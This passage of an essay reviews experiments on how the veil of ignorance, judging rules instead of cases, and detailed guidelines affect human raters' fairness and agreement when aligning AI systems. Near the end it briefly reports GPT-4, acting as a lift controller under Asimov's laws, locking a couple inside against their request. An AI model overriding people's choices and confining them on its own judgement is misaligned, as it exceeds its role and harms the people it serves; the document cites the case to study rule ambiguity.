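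Another possibility is that participants took the original wording as a hint about the right answer. "Most disadvantaged" invites sympathy, while "as many trees as possible" could be a production target. People who know their field have a reason to ignore the hint, but people behind a veil have less information to guide their choice. Study 5 removed both the explanation and the hint. A neutral description such as "help in the two sparsest fields" would remove only the hint.

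Study 5 may also have been too small to detect the effect. Study 1 had about as many people, and its confidence interval runs from under a third of the estimate to four times the estimate. With the same precision, an odds ratio of 2.6 would have an interval from about 0.7 to 10, which includes 1, so it wouldn't be significant. Gabriel and McKee write that the preference for helping the disadvantaged appeared in all five versions of the game. That may be true of the people behind the veil, but in study 5 they didn't differ significantly from the controls.

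### Keeping a choice that no longer pays

The researchers also wanted to know whether people would stand by their choice once the veil was gone, which they called reflective endorsement. After the round, when participants knew their field and had seen what everyone received, the researchers gave each of them a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round.

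The informative participants are those who gained from their principle in the first round and would lose from it in the second. In the invented table, someone in field 1 who chose the prioritarian principle got 8 trees instead of 4. If they move to field 4, they get 24 trees by keeping the principle and 32 by switching.

Among people in this situation, those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their principle, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3 in studies 1 to 3. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference. In study 2, the result depended heavily on which principle people had chosen:

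| First choice | Kept it, veil group | Kept it, control group |
|---|---|---|
| **Prioritarian principle** | 66% | 30% |
| **Maximisation principle** | 29% | 33% |

The veil didn't make people stick to whichever principle they had chosen. About seven in ten of those who had chosen maximisation behind the veil gave it up when it no longer benefited them.

The two groups in this comparison differ more than random assignment would suggest, because people entered it partly through their own first choice. The test included only people who had gained from the principle they chose and would now lose. A control in a dense field who chose the prioritarian principle out of conviction didn't gain from it, so they were left out. Someone with the same conviction behind the veil might have landed in a sparse field and been included. The controls in the test are therefore disproportionately people who had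 picked whichever principle benefited them. The numbers in study 2 fit this account, since only 96 of the 262 people in the test came from the veil group.

This sorting could produce a gap even if the veil changed nobody's mind, but a rough calculation suggests that it can't explain the whole gap between 66% and 30%. Suppose that only committed prioritarians keep the principle when it costs them. Since 30% of the controls who had gained from it kept it, committed prioritarians make up at most 30% of people. If they were 66% of those who chose the principle behind the veil, at most 45% (0.30/0.66) of the veil group could have chosen it, but Weidinger and colleagues report that a majority did. The veil therefore seems to have changed what some people would stand by, though the groups are small enough for chance to have contributed.

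Participants may also have kept their principle because of the order of the questions, since they explained their first choice just before making the second. Someone who had just written that a principle was fair to everyone would look inconsistent if they then dropped it, while someone who wrote that it got them more trees would not. People behind the veil who mentioned fairness were more likely to keep their principle, with an odds ratio of 4.8 in study 2, but this could equally reflect real conviction or a wish to look consistent.

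Participants also lost nothing by keeping the principle, because nobody played the second round. All of study 2 took about 11 minutes. In study 3, the researchers had to exclude 421 of 707 people from this test because they had harvested so much or so little that their rank in the group had changed. A developer who wants a stable alignment target would need to know what people think weeks later and after hearing opposing arguments.

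Other research gives some reason to expect people's answers to change. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, describe experiments on health inequality in which people learned more about the implications of their first answers, or watched a video of characters arguing about the trade-off. Participants became less averse to inequality, though they still cared about it a great deal. The experiments had few participants.

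### A test of the veil, not of rule-making

Both groups chose a principle, and neither judged individual cases of the assistant's behaviour, so both belong in the "rule" row of the two-by-two table from the campaign example. They differed in whether participants knew their own position. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the veil and can't show whether raters who set rules are fairer than raters who judge single cases.

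The control group's choices are evidence against the simplest version of that hope. Its members chose a general principle for an AI system, and they still tended to choose the one that benefited them. But the principle applied to only one round, and they already knew their field. Buchanan and Tullock would have predicted this result, since they expected people to choose fair rules only when the rules would apply for longer than people could foresee their own interests. A principle for fifty rounds, with a new field in each, would test their argument better.

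The experiment also had no group of outside observers, whose position is closer to that of ordinary raters. Aguiar and colleagues had found such observers fairer than people behind a veil. Schokkaert and Tarroux report a similar pattern in other comparisons, with people behind a veil mostly less inclined than observers to favour the worse-off. In one of these studies, Amiel and colleagues asked students to compare distributions of income in an imaginary country with five regions. Except in Israel, students who imagined living in one of the regions, without knowing which, were less likely than observers to prefer the more equal distribution.

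The researchers acknowledge that their setting was narrow. They say in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) that they would like to see results for other uses of AI and in other cultures. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel call the work a proof of concept and add that experiments like theirs can't replace democratic ways of deciding.

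The prioritarian principle can also fail when each AI system applies it separately. *Towards Just AI Systems* argues that the worst-off people in society won't necessarily become better off if every system helps the worst-off people it deals with. Suppose that Ann has 1 tree and 9 fish, while Ben has 4 trees and 1 fish, all of equal value. An assistant that can give 3 trees to one of them will choose Ann because she has fewer trees. Ben, who is poorer overall, stays at a total of 5, though the 3 trees would have raised him to 8.

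### The worst-off or the greater total

Weidinger and colleagues found that a veil of ignorance moved people towards helping the worst-off, but in the moral dilemmas of Huang and colleagues, it moved them towards saving the larger number. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take the dilemmas as support for consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. Weidinger and Gabriel describe priority for the worst-off as a good starting point for AI. The veil therefore seems to lead to two different principles, though a developer may have hoped it would reveal a single impartial one.

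Writing out the options removes much of the conflict between the two principles. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes a ventilator dilemma in which giving the machine to the younger patient saves more years in total and also raises the shorter of the two lives from 25 years to 65. Maximizing total years and maximizing the shorter life therefore both favor the younger patient.

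On the footbridge, somebody dies whether or not anyone pushes, so the worst outcome is equally bad either way. A common extension of maximin breaks such ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, who dies if nobody pushes and lives if somebody does. It therefore favours pushing, as does counting lives. The same reasoning applies to the hospital, the charities and the self-driving car. A utilitarian and someone who puts the worst-off first would make the same choices in all these dilemmas, but they would choose differently in the harvesting game, where the assistant collects more trees by helping those who already have plenty. One person could therefore produce both sets of results by following a single principle throughout.

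Without a veil of ignorance, people also sometimes favor the greatest total benefit and sometimes protect the individual, and which they do seems to depend a good deal on the problem. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of lay attitudes to rationing, asked people whether to send a lifeboat to save five people or one, and the overwhelming majority chose the five. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants chose between harming one person and spreading a larger total harm across a group. They protected the individual in 59% of their choices.

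The kind of good being distributed could still matter. Trees and seconds of harm come in small amounts, whereas a life is saved or lost. Testing this would require a medical dilemma in which the principles lead to different choices. For example, one patient will die at 30 and another at 60, and a doctor can give the first 5 more years or the second 15. Helping the second produces the larger total, 105 years against 95, but the shorter life then ends at 30 instead of 35. If people behind a veil chose the larger total here but the sparse fields in the harvesting game, the kind of good would be a likely reason.

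The short list of options probably explains some of the prioritarian result as well. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups had four principles and mostly chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, an option the harvesting game didn't offer. In the invented table, someone who wants a minimum of 8 trees and the highest average after that has to choose the prioritarian principle, while someone content with a minimum of 4 will choose maximisation. Some participants who chose the prioritarian principle may therefore only have wanted a guaranteed minimum. But people given a longer list don't always choose the compromise. Schokkaert and Tarroux cite a study of a large and varied German sample in which half the participants chose equal shares, 40% chose to help the worst-off as much as possible and only 10% chose the largest total.

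No direct replication with people seems to have appeared by late 2026, but researchers have run veil-of-ignorance experiments on language models. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of language-model agents in place of the students. The highest average income with a guaranteed minimum was the choice of 29 of 33 AI groups, compared with 23 of 34 human ones. The result changed with the model and the language. Groups running on Chinese models chose to maximise the lowest income 14 times out of 33, and groups running on American models 4 times. When the agents' descriptions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 in English. Dong, Ma and colleagues gave veil-of-ignorance surveys to four open models and also found that some leaned towards equality and others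 towards the highest total.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) raises the question of whether a language model could come closer to Rawls's chooser than a person can, since a wealthy person behind a veil of ignorance still has a lifetime's experience of wealth. The differences between models make this doubtful. A model has no field of its own to protect, but its answer still depends on who trained it and which language it is using.

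## Experiments comparing judgements of general rules with judgements of single cases

Testing how setting rules affects raters' judgements requires asking some people about a case and others about a rule that covers it, without hiding participants' own positions from them. Psychologists have done this with rescues, university admissions and medical treatment. Their participants mostly had nothing to gain from the answers, so they resemble ordinary raters more closely than people behind a veil of ignorance do.

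In the two largest sets of experiments, people favoured equality more when they judged a general rule than when they judged a single case. It is harder to say whether judging a rule also made them more impartial, because the researchers weren't testing for that.

### A surgeon and an unemployed man

*Should you save the more useful?* (Caviola, Schubert and Mogensen, 2021) reports eight experiments with 2,310 people in Britain and the United States. In the first, a volcano has erupted on an island and there is time to rescue only one of two men. Allen is a doctor who performs a rare kind of life-saving heart surgery, and Bob has long been unemployed. Participants who imagined making this decision themselves leaned towards saving Allen, with an average of 5.28 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is strong agreement. Others judged a government policy that, in such emergencies, gives priority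 to people who contribute more to society, and their average was 3.80.

Unlike the rescue, the policy puts a government in charge and leaves out the names. The second experiment therefore asked some participants about a government and others about a group of friends with a boat. Participants in both groups judged either a single rescue or a rule. Support was lower for the rule, and who was deciding made no significant difference. A third experiment found the same pattern in scenarios about a firefighter and a telemarketer, a generous donor and a homeless person, and a hospital with too few kidneys.

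Perhaps the rule was just too broad. Someone can want to save the surgeon without trusting officials to rank everybody's usefulness. Caviola and colleagues answered this with a rule that covered only doctors and unemployed people with the same medical need, and only if no other consideration spoke against it. They also tested a "precedent", in which the decision-makers adopt the rule while dealing with an actual emergency. Average support was as follows:

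| Scenario | This case only | Rule adopted during a case | Rule with no case at hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kidney, broad rule** | 5.18 | 4.41 | 3.28 |
| **Kidney, narrow rule** | 5.10 | 4.23 | 3.91 |
| **Burning building, narrow rule** | 5.08 | 4.00 | 3.68 |

The narrow rules got between 1.2 and 1.4 points less support than the cases they covered, compared with 1.9 points less for the broad rule. Breadth may explain part of the gap, but not most. Support for the broad rule was also more than a point higher when an emergency prompted it, which fits Schauer's warning that the case at hand can sway people's view of a general rule. For the narrow rules, the increase was too small to be statistically significant.

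In the last experiment, the captain of a sinking lifeboat proposes throwing one person overboard to save the rest. Support averaged 4.55 for doing it once and 3.69 for making it the cruise line's policy. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people are more utilitarian about single cases, meaning that they look for the greatest total benefit, and more deontological about rules, meaning that they give more weight to duties and prohibitions, such as treating people equally or not killing.

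### Why people resist the rule

Participants thought the rule was less fair than the single decision and more likely to do harm in the long run, for example by allowing favouritism. To test whether harm was their real concern, Caviola and colleagues told some of them that the government would change the hospital's administration the next day and that the policy would then lapse, so it could only apply to the present case. Support for this temporary policy was 4.09, about the same as for a lasting policy (4.22) and well below support for a one-off decision (4.97).

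This suggests that people object to the rule itself. But the hospital board in the scenario doesn't know that its policy is about to lapse, so participants were judging a board that intended to rank patients by usefulness from then on. They may have disliked that intention regardless of its effects.

Another explanation is that people hate weighing one life against another and do it only when an emergency forces them to. Setting a rule means making that trade in advance, when there still seems to be time to buy another boat or find another kidney. People may also feel that rules treat patients mechanically, without regard to their circumstances. Caviola and colleagues think several of these causes probably contribute.

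The difference shrinks when people see both questions together. In the seventh experiment, one group rated a one-off rescue in one city and a matching rule in another, on the same page. Three quarters gave both the same rating. The average gap was 0.24 points, compared with 1.09 points between groups who saw only one of the two.

People narrowed the gap mainly by changing their minds about the case. Support for the one-off rescue was 5.15 when judged alone and 4.57 when judged beside the rule. Support for the rule was 4.06 alone and 4.33 beside the case, which is not a significant change. In the kidney experiment, however, a vivid emergency raised support for the broad rule from 3.28 to 4.41, which suggests that judgements of rules are not always more stable than judgements of cases.

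### Disagreement about the rule

In these experiments, raters mostly agreed with one another less when they set rules than when they judged single cases. In the seventh experiment, the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how widely they spread, was 1.28 for the single rescue and 1.86 for the rule. The rule also had the wider spread in nearly every other comparison. Part of the difference comes from the scale, since an average above 5 leaves little room for higher ratings, but a developer would still see more disagreement about rules.

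People's general attitudes also seemed to affect their view of the policy more than their view of the rescue. In the first experiment, those who scored higher on a measure of empathic concern were less likely to support the policy (a correlation of −0.31) but about as likely as others to save Allen (0.06). Willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others correlated more strongly with support for the policy (0.49) than with saving Allen (0.23). Asking raters about a rule may therefore bring out their moral principles and the disagreements between those principles.

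The same experiment also measured "impartial beneficence", the view that everyone's welfare matters equally, including strangers'. Participants' scores predicted neither answer, which suggests that people who resist the policy aren't simply more impartial than the others.

### The opposite direction from the veil

Huang and colleagues found that reasoning behind a veil of ignorance made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. But judging a general rule instead of a single case made people less willing to do so in the lifeboat dilemma, which is similar to the footbridge dilemma that Huang and colleagues used.

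In the surgeon's case, suppose that Allen, if he lives, will save four patients who would otherwise die (the number is invented). Someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if the rescuers choose Allen and a 1 in 6 chance if they choose Bob. A self-interested person behind a veil would therefore want the rule that most of these participants were reluctant to support.

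In dilemmas like these, a rule-making frame and the veil seem to push people in opposite directions, so a developer can't treat the frame as a weaker version of the veil. A procedure that used both might leave raters' judgements roughly unchanged. This is a guess from separate studies with different wording, and testing it would require an experiment that varied generality and the veil together.

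### Choosing applicants and choosing admissions policies

Munguia Gomez and Levine (2022), in *The policy-people gap*, compared judgements of rules and cases in university admissions and hiring. *Fairness and Merit in the Selection of Advantaged and Disadvantaged Applicants* (Munguia Gomez, 2023) describes the experiments at length. Some participants chose between an applicant with better test scores from a richer family and one with lower scores from a poorer family. Others chose between two policies, each of which would admit one of these kinds of applicant. Both groups saw the same table of scores and incomes. To check that the dilemma was realistic, the researchers surveyed 35 admissions officers, half of whom had faced it, and 108 management professors, 86% of whom could remember a similar choice when hiring colleagues.

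The main experiments gave these results:

| Participants | Number | Chose the higher-scoring applicant | Chose the policy favouring such applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Admissions officers** | 190 | 70% | 37% |
| **Technology workers hiring an engineer** | 360 | 64% | 53% |
| **General public, policy covering one pair of applicants** | 802 | 57% | 46% |
| **US graduates, no instruction about priorities** | 716 | 55% | 29% |

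(In the hiring experiment, the choice was between a man who scored 8.1 on a coding test and a woman who scored 8.0.)

Most of the officers wanted to admit the higher-scoring applicant, but most also wanted a policy that would turn such applicants away in favour of poorer ones. The researchers recruited them at a professional conference, and nearly all had worked in admissions for at least a year. Each officer answered both questions, one straight after the other. The published statistics imply that, of the 171 who made both choices, 57 preferred the higher-scoring applicant but the policy favouring the poorer ones, and 11 did the reverse. The gap therefore persisted despite the officers' experience and an obvious opportunity to be consistent.

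Most participants made their answers match when Caviola and colleagues put the rescue and the rule on one page, so it seems odd that these officers didn't. Perhaps the layout matters, since the officers finished one choice before starting the other. They may also have had a reason for the difference between their answers that they were willing to defend.

Munguia Gomez thinks that people choosing between individuals ask what each applicant has earned, which he calls microjustice, while people choosing a policy think more about the overall pattern of who gets in, which he calls macrojustice. In the experiment with 802 people, those choosing between individuals gave more weight to accomplishments and hard work, as this theory predicts. However, the pattern appeared only among people who rated their motives after choosing, which weakens the evidence because they may have been explaining a choice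 they had made for other reasons.

A later experiment changed the motive directly by telling some participants that their university gave priority to a fair overall distribution of places. The gap between choices about individuals and choices about policies fell from 26 percentage points to 14, nearly all because people choosing between individuals chose differently. Their opinions about which choice was fair hardly changed, so they may have been following the university's wishes rather than their own view.

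### How much depends on the word "policy"

The policy in the third row of the table applied to a single pair of applicants, and the university could replace it the following year. Choosing the policy had the same result as choosing the applicant, but the two groups still differed by 11 points. So part of the effect must come from thinking of a choice as a policy. The rest probably depends on what the policy covers. In another experiment in the supplement, *The Policy-People Gap*, 65% chose the higher-scoring individual, compared with 51% for a narrow policy, 48% for a broad one and 41% for an abstract one.

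Calling the policy a "rule" made almost no difference, as 35% chose the higher-scoring option under that name and 36% under the other name. The gap between judgements of policies and judgements of single cases also appeared in 24 of 25 combinations of scores and incomes, and in 15 of 16 preregistered experiments.

Other changes to the question mattered at least as much as generality. When the researchers drew attention to the adversity an applicant had faced, 46% chose the higher-scoring individual and 44% chose the policy of favouring higher scorers, so there was nearly no gap. In another experiment, they steered people towards either objective information or their own values. Among participants choosing between individuals, 82% of those steered towards objective information picked the higher scorer, compared with 48% of those steered towards their own values. That 34-point difference is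 larger than the gap between individuals and policies in the same experiment, which ranged from 13 to 27 points. A developer who wanted raters to consider disadvantage could apparently just mention it instead of asking for a rule.

The effect of choosing a policy shrank a little when people began to apply it, but most of it remained. In an experiment with 1,009 participants, half chose a policy and then chose between applicants in eight more pairs to "fine-tune" it. At the start, 50% of the policy group favoured the higher-scoring type, compared with 71% of the people who judged individuals. In the later rounds, the figures were about 58% and 74%. Raters who write a rule and then rate examples might likewise move partway back towards their case-by-case judgements.

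### Whether choosing a policy made people more impartial

Paulo and Pölzler's test for impartiality is whether people's own circumstances predict their answers less well. This is better than testing whether people favour poorer applicants, because someone from a poor family who favours poor applicants is just as partial as a rich person who favours rich ones.

The researchers recorded participants' sex, age, race, income, education and politics. If choosing a policy weakened the influence of income, for example, richer and poorer participants would differ more in their choices between individuals than in their choices between policies. Munguia Gomez found a clear pattern of this kind only for education. When choosing between individuals, highly educated participants favoured the higher-scoring applicant more than others did, so their individual and policy choices differed more. They may have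 seen themselves in that applicant and thought less about the resemblance when choosing a policy.

That hint comes from one of six characteristics. The participants weren't competing for a place, so they may have had little bias for a policy to remove. The ten party supporters in the campaign example would be a harder test, because each wants one side to win.

Agreement didn't consistently improve either. Two admissions officers picked at random would make the same choice about 58% of the time for applicants and 54% for policies. Among the graduates in the last row of the table, the figures are 50% and 59%. Asking about general rules instead of single cases changed how many people chose each option, and whether that raised or lowered agreement depended on how they had been split on the single cases.

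### One patient or a thousand

In 1990, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported that doctors and students often made different decisions about one patient than about a group of similar patients. In one scenario, students were more likely to recommend a risky but worthwhile treatment for one woman with a blood condition than for many such women. If this were a general tendency, it would help explain why doctors depart from guidelines, which usually rest on evidence about groups.

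DeKay's team failed to reproduce the result in 2000, with a sample large enough to detect it, according to *Are medical treatments for individuals and groups like single-play and multiple-play gambles?* (DeKay, Hershey and colleagues, 2006). When the team improved the wording of the answers, people were slightly more likely to recommend the treatment for the group than for an individual, the opposite of the original finding.

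In the 2006 experiment, 69 junior doctors and medical students and 99 undergraduates ranked nine flu vaccines, along with the option of no vaccine, for either one patient or a thousand. In the scenario, a new strain of flu would infect 600 people in every 1,000 without a vaccine. Each vaccine reduced that number but also caused some bad reactions, which were twice as bad as the flu. With the best one, 150 people would catch the flu and 50 would have a reaction.

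The original study described risks as probabilities for the individual and as numbers of people for the group, so either the number of patients or the way the risks were described could have produced its result. DeKay and colleagues varied the two separately. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the average rank of no vaccine was nearly the same for one patient (8.39) as for a thousand (8.18). The undergraduates still expected vaccination to look better for a thousand patients than for one. People's predictions about how a change of frame would affect them may be a poor guide for developers.

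Deciding for a thousand patients isn't quite the same as making a rule, since the group could be a single batch of cases. A study by Hux, Levinton and Naylor (1994) comes closer to testing a rule. According to DeKay and colleagues, it found no evidence that doctors were more or less willing to prescribe a drug to one patient than to recommend it in a practice guideline.

A rule mattered for rescues and admissions but not for prescriptions, possibly because of how people decide for groups. DeKay and colleagues suggest that people don't add up gains and losses across patients, but give everyone whatever they would give one patient. That works when the treatment is good for each patient on balance, but not when saving Allen means leaving Bob. Generality may therefore matter mainly where people compete for something scarce, and much less for questions such as how an assistant should explain a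 drug's side effects. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

### Judging several cases together

People who think about a rule may also call several cases to mind, so researchers need to know what effect comparing cases has by itself. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) studied punitive damages, the money a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant, in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (later published in the *Stanford Law Review*). People awarded more for fraud than for a physical injury when they saw one case at a time, but more for the injury when they saw the two together.

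The researchers attribute this to what they call category-bound thinking. People who see only one case compare it with others of its kind, so the fraud seems shocking next to other frauds, while the injury seems less remarkable next to other injuries. Seeing the cases side by side makes people compare fraud with physical harm, which most people think is worse.

They also describe a "translation problem". People largely agree about which of two frauds deserves the harsher punishment, but have no shared idea of how many dollars the punishment should be. Raters who score requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100 face a similar difficulty. A developer avoids much of this difficulty by asking raters which of two answers is better, but both answers are usually to the same request, so this doesn't help raters compare one kind of harm with another.

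Some evidence from real courts fits this account. Judges hear many sorts of case, while a jury usually hears only one case. In data that Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells analysed, judges set punitive damages at a much higher multiple of compensation when someone had been physically hurt, while juries used about the same multiple either way. But Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002), in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, warn that nobody has shown that judges mentally compare different sorts of case.

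In *Problematic Perhaps, but Not Irrational* (2002), the legal scholar Mark Kelman doubted that coherence matters so much and argued that people may often judge better without a view of the whole. Sunstein and colleagues reply that they disagree with him less than his commentary implies. His objection also applies to the surgeon's case. People who saw the rescue and the rule together gave more consistent answers because they became less keen to save Allen. If their initial view about Allen was right, the comparison led them to answers that were consistent but wrong.

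Struchiner, de Almeida and Hannikainen (2020), in *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox*, asked lay people and professional judges legal questions both in the abstract and through particular disputes. Members of both groups sometimes reached opposite conclusions in the two forms. Legal experience, like experience in admissions, doesn't seem to guarantee that a person's general views match their verdicts.

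### Writing a rule or answering comparisons

When people's rules and verdicts conflict, a developer could ask them which they prefer. Lee and colleagues (2019) did something like this in *WeBuildAI*, a project with a Pittsburgh food charity that needed an algorithm to decide which organisations should get donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each made a series of choices between two possible recipients, which differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received a donation. The researchers trained a model of each person's choices. The same people also wrote an explicit rule by giving points to each factor, then saw the trained model and the rule-based one and picked the one that represented them better.

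Most participants picked the model trained on their comparisons. This is some evidence against the idea that people's rules express their considered views and their verdicts are only rough data. But it was an early result from a small group, and the problem involved a handful of measurable factors. A person may know which organisation should get the food without knowing how many points poverty is worth. That difficulty doesn't arise when someone is asked whether an assistant should help all political parties, because they don't have to choose any numbers.

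People can also feel well represented by a model that isn't impartial. A recipient organisation, for example, could feel perfectly represented by a model that sends it more food. The project dealt with conflicts between people afterwards, by using each person's chosen model to cast a vote on where a donation should go.

Later work has raised doubts about whether people's judgements of single cases are stable. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants changed their answers roughly 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. A model trained on one session would therefore learn some answers that participants didn't give consistently. The study retested only choices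 between individual patients, so it doesn't show whether the same people's views on a general rule about kidneys would be more stable.

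## Studies of raters who apply written rules

Once a developer has chosen a rule, someone still has to apply it, and raters may apply an even-handed rule in a partisan way. Suppose the ten raters in the campaign example agree that the assistant should help any party with a campaign message unless the message is misleading. A volunteer for party A asks for a message warning that B will close the local hospital, when B has only promised to review its funding. A volunteer for B asks for an equally exaggerated message about A. If each rater excuses the exaggeration that helps their own side and objects to the other, they vote 6 to 4 to help A and 6 to 4 to turn B away, which is the same partisan result as before they agreed on the rule.

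Researchers who study how raters apply written rules have mostly measured how much the raters agree, because a company that trains a system on its policy wants labels that don't depend on who assigned them. These researchers have found that detailed rules can make raters agree much more, but it is less clear that the rules make raters more impartial.

### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

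Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave 60 crowd workers in Britain the same 200 Twitter posts and asked which ones were hateful. Every post had split an earlier set of annotators two to one, so these were harder than ordinary posts. The researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups of 20 with different instructions:

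| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a one-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 80% of all labels fall in one category, two people who label at random in that proportion will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The published figures imply about this split in all three groups. Agreement of 74% is therefore only slightly better than chance, while 94% is much better.

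Annotators given the short definition, which said that hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members, disagreed about as much as people who were giving their own opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. Developers who ask raters to set rules may face the same problem, because people asked for a rule will usually write a sentence rather than a manual.

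Röttger and colleagues think that neither kind of instruction is better in general. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should encourage annotators to differ, while a company that has to enforce one policy should discourage disagreement and treat each instance as a sign that an annotator made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. Filling the gaps takes a lot of text. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, were 300 pages long.

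### Judging whether a rule is broken

Even when a rule is clear, raters' answers depend on how a developer asks the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothes, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on a forum. Each code listed three features, and an item with any of them broke the code. Some participants read the code and said whether an item broke it. Others didn't see the code and said which of the three features the item had, and the researchers used their answers to work out whether it broke the code. Each code covered 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each way.

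The pet code bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive. In an example with invented numbers, two groups of 20 people see a photograph of a biggish dog showing its teeth. The first group answers questions only about the dog's features. Eight people call it just large, 2 just aggressive and 1 both, so 11 describe a banned dog. The second group reads the code, and 8 people say the dog breaks it. A majority vote would therefore ban the dog based on the first group's answers but allow it based on the second's.

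People who judged violations were consistently more lenient, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for dogs and meals, and less than 8 for clothes and comments. The two groups gave significantly different labels to more than a third of the items under the meals code.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone. Suppose that a rater thinks there is a probability p that the dog really counts as large. Banning it does less expected harm than admitting it if

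p > (harm of a wrongful ban) / (harm of a wrongful ban + harm of a wrongful admission)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the rater should ban the dog whenever p is above 50%. If a wrongful ban is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67%. At that threshold, a rater who is 60% sure the dog is large can describe it as large and still find no violation.

The researchers tested some other explanations. Telling the first group what the features were for, such as finding dogs suited to small indoor spaces, did not remove the gap. The gap also remained whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the features, and whether the question was about breaking the code or complying with it. One weakness is that the researchers recruited people for each group in batches instead of randomly assigning each person, but the gap remained when they adjusted for demographic differences.

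The same gap appeared in AI models trained on the feature labels, which found too many violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it would have if 50% to 95% of the training data had been thrown away.

Raters can easily give some people more benefit of the doubt than others, as they did with the hospital messages, and their leniency is then a bias. The experiment with photographs of dogs is weak evidence about this kind of bias, because few people take sides about dogs. In a preliminary check on forum comments, switching between the two kinds of label changed the predicted rate of violations by similar amounts for comments that mentioned men (13.5 points) and women (14.6 points). Asking raters only about features might make it harder for partisans to favor their side, since they would have to misdescribe a message to get the verdict they want. But the resulting system would be stricter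 than people want when they judge violations directly.

### When principles conflict or don't decide

Developers often have a list of principles instead of one rule, and the principles may favour different answers. Buyl and colleagues define alignment discretion as annotators' freedom to decide which answer is better in light of the principles. They distinguish three situations. In a consensus, at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. In a conflict, two principles favour different answers. For example, "be helpful" might favour telling someone to take an aspirin, while "refer to experts" favours telling them to see a doctor. In a case of indifference, no principle favours either answer.

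To find out how common these situations are, they applied 21 candidate principles for an AI constitution to two public datasets of human choices about safety, one from Anthropic and the other called PKU-SafeRLHF. A language model, GPT-4o, judged which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, they agreed or all favoured neither answer.

When the principles agreed, the human annotators chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset. In the other dataset they did so 14% to 20% of the time, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which seems too harsh. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, and nobody had asked the annotators to follow these 21. Some of the disagreement may also come from how GPT-4o read the principles.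 GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but only because it had defined the consensus.

When principles conflicted, the annotators' choices showed which ones they cared about most. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight, w, chosen so that σ(w₁ − w₂) matched how often annotators sided with the first principle over the second. The same function turns a reward model's scores into probabilities. No principle won every time, but in Anthropic's dataset the annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one would expect in data collected to make a model harmless.

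Buyl and colleagues then compared the annotators' ranking of the principles with the rankings implied by trained models' choices. Twenty-one principles make 210 pairs, and a random ranking would put about half of them in the opposite order from the annotators. The reward models the researchers trained reversed between 14% and 21% of the pairs, so they had learned the annotators' priorities fairly well. The language models trained against those reward models reversed between 44% and 71%, and their rankings were no closer to the annotators' than before the training. For Llama 3 on Anthropic's data, for example, the figure went from 69% to 71%.

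If that result holds generally, a developer could collect perfectly impartial judgements and still not get an impartial assistant. But the researchers measured the language models' priorities by asking them to choose between two answers. Reinforcement learning trains a model to write answers, and it may improve those answers without changing how the model judges answers written by others.

### Twelve readings of one rule

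A single rule can also support several verdicts. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), by a Princeton-led team, describes a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or, by inaction, to let them come to harm. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during the outbreak of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in. It later let them out under the same law, on the grounds that keeping them longer might do more harm than good.

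He et al. turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into rules, such as "minimize long-term risks for humanity". Five language models then judged whether an assistant's answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models gave differing verdicts in more than half of the conversations. They differed in more than 85% of conversations for a rule on recognising equality and another on wanting only humanity's benefit.

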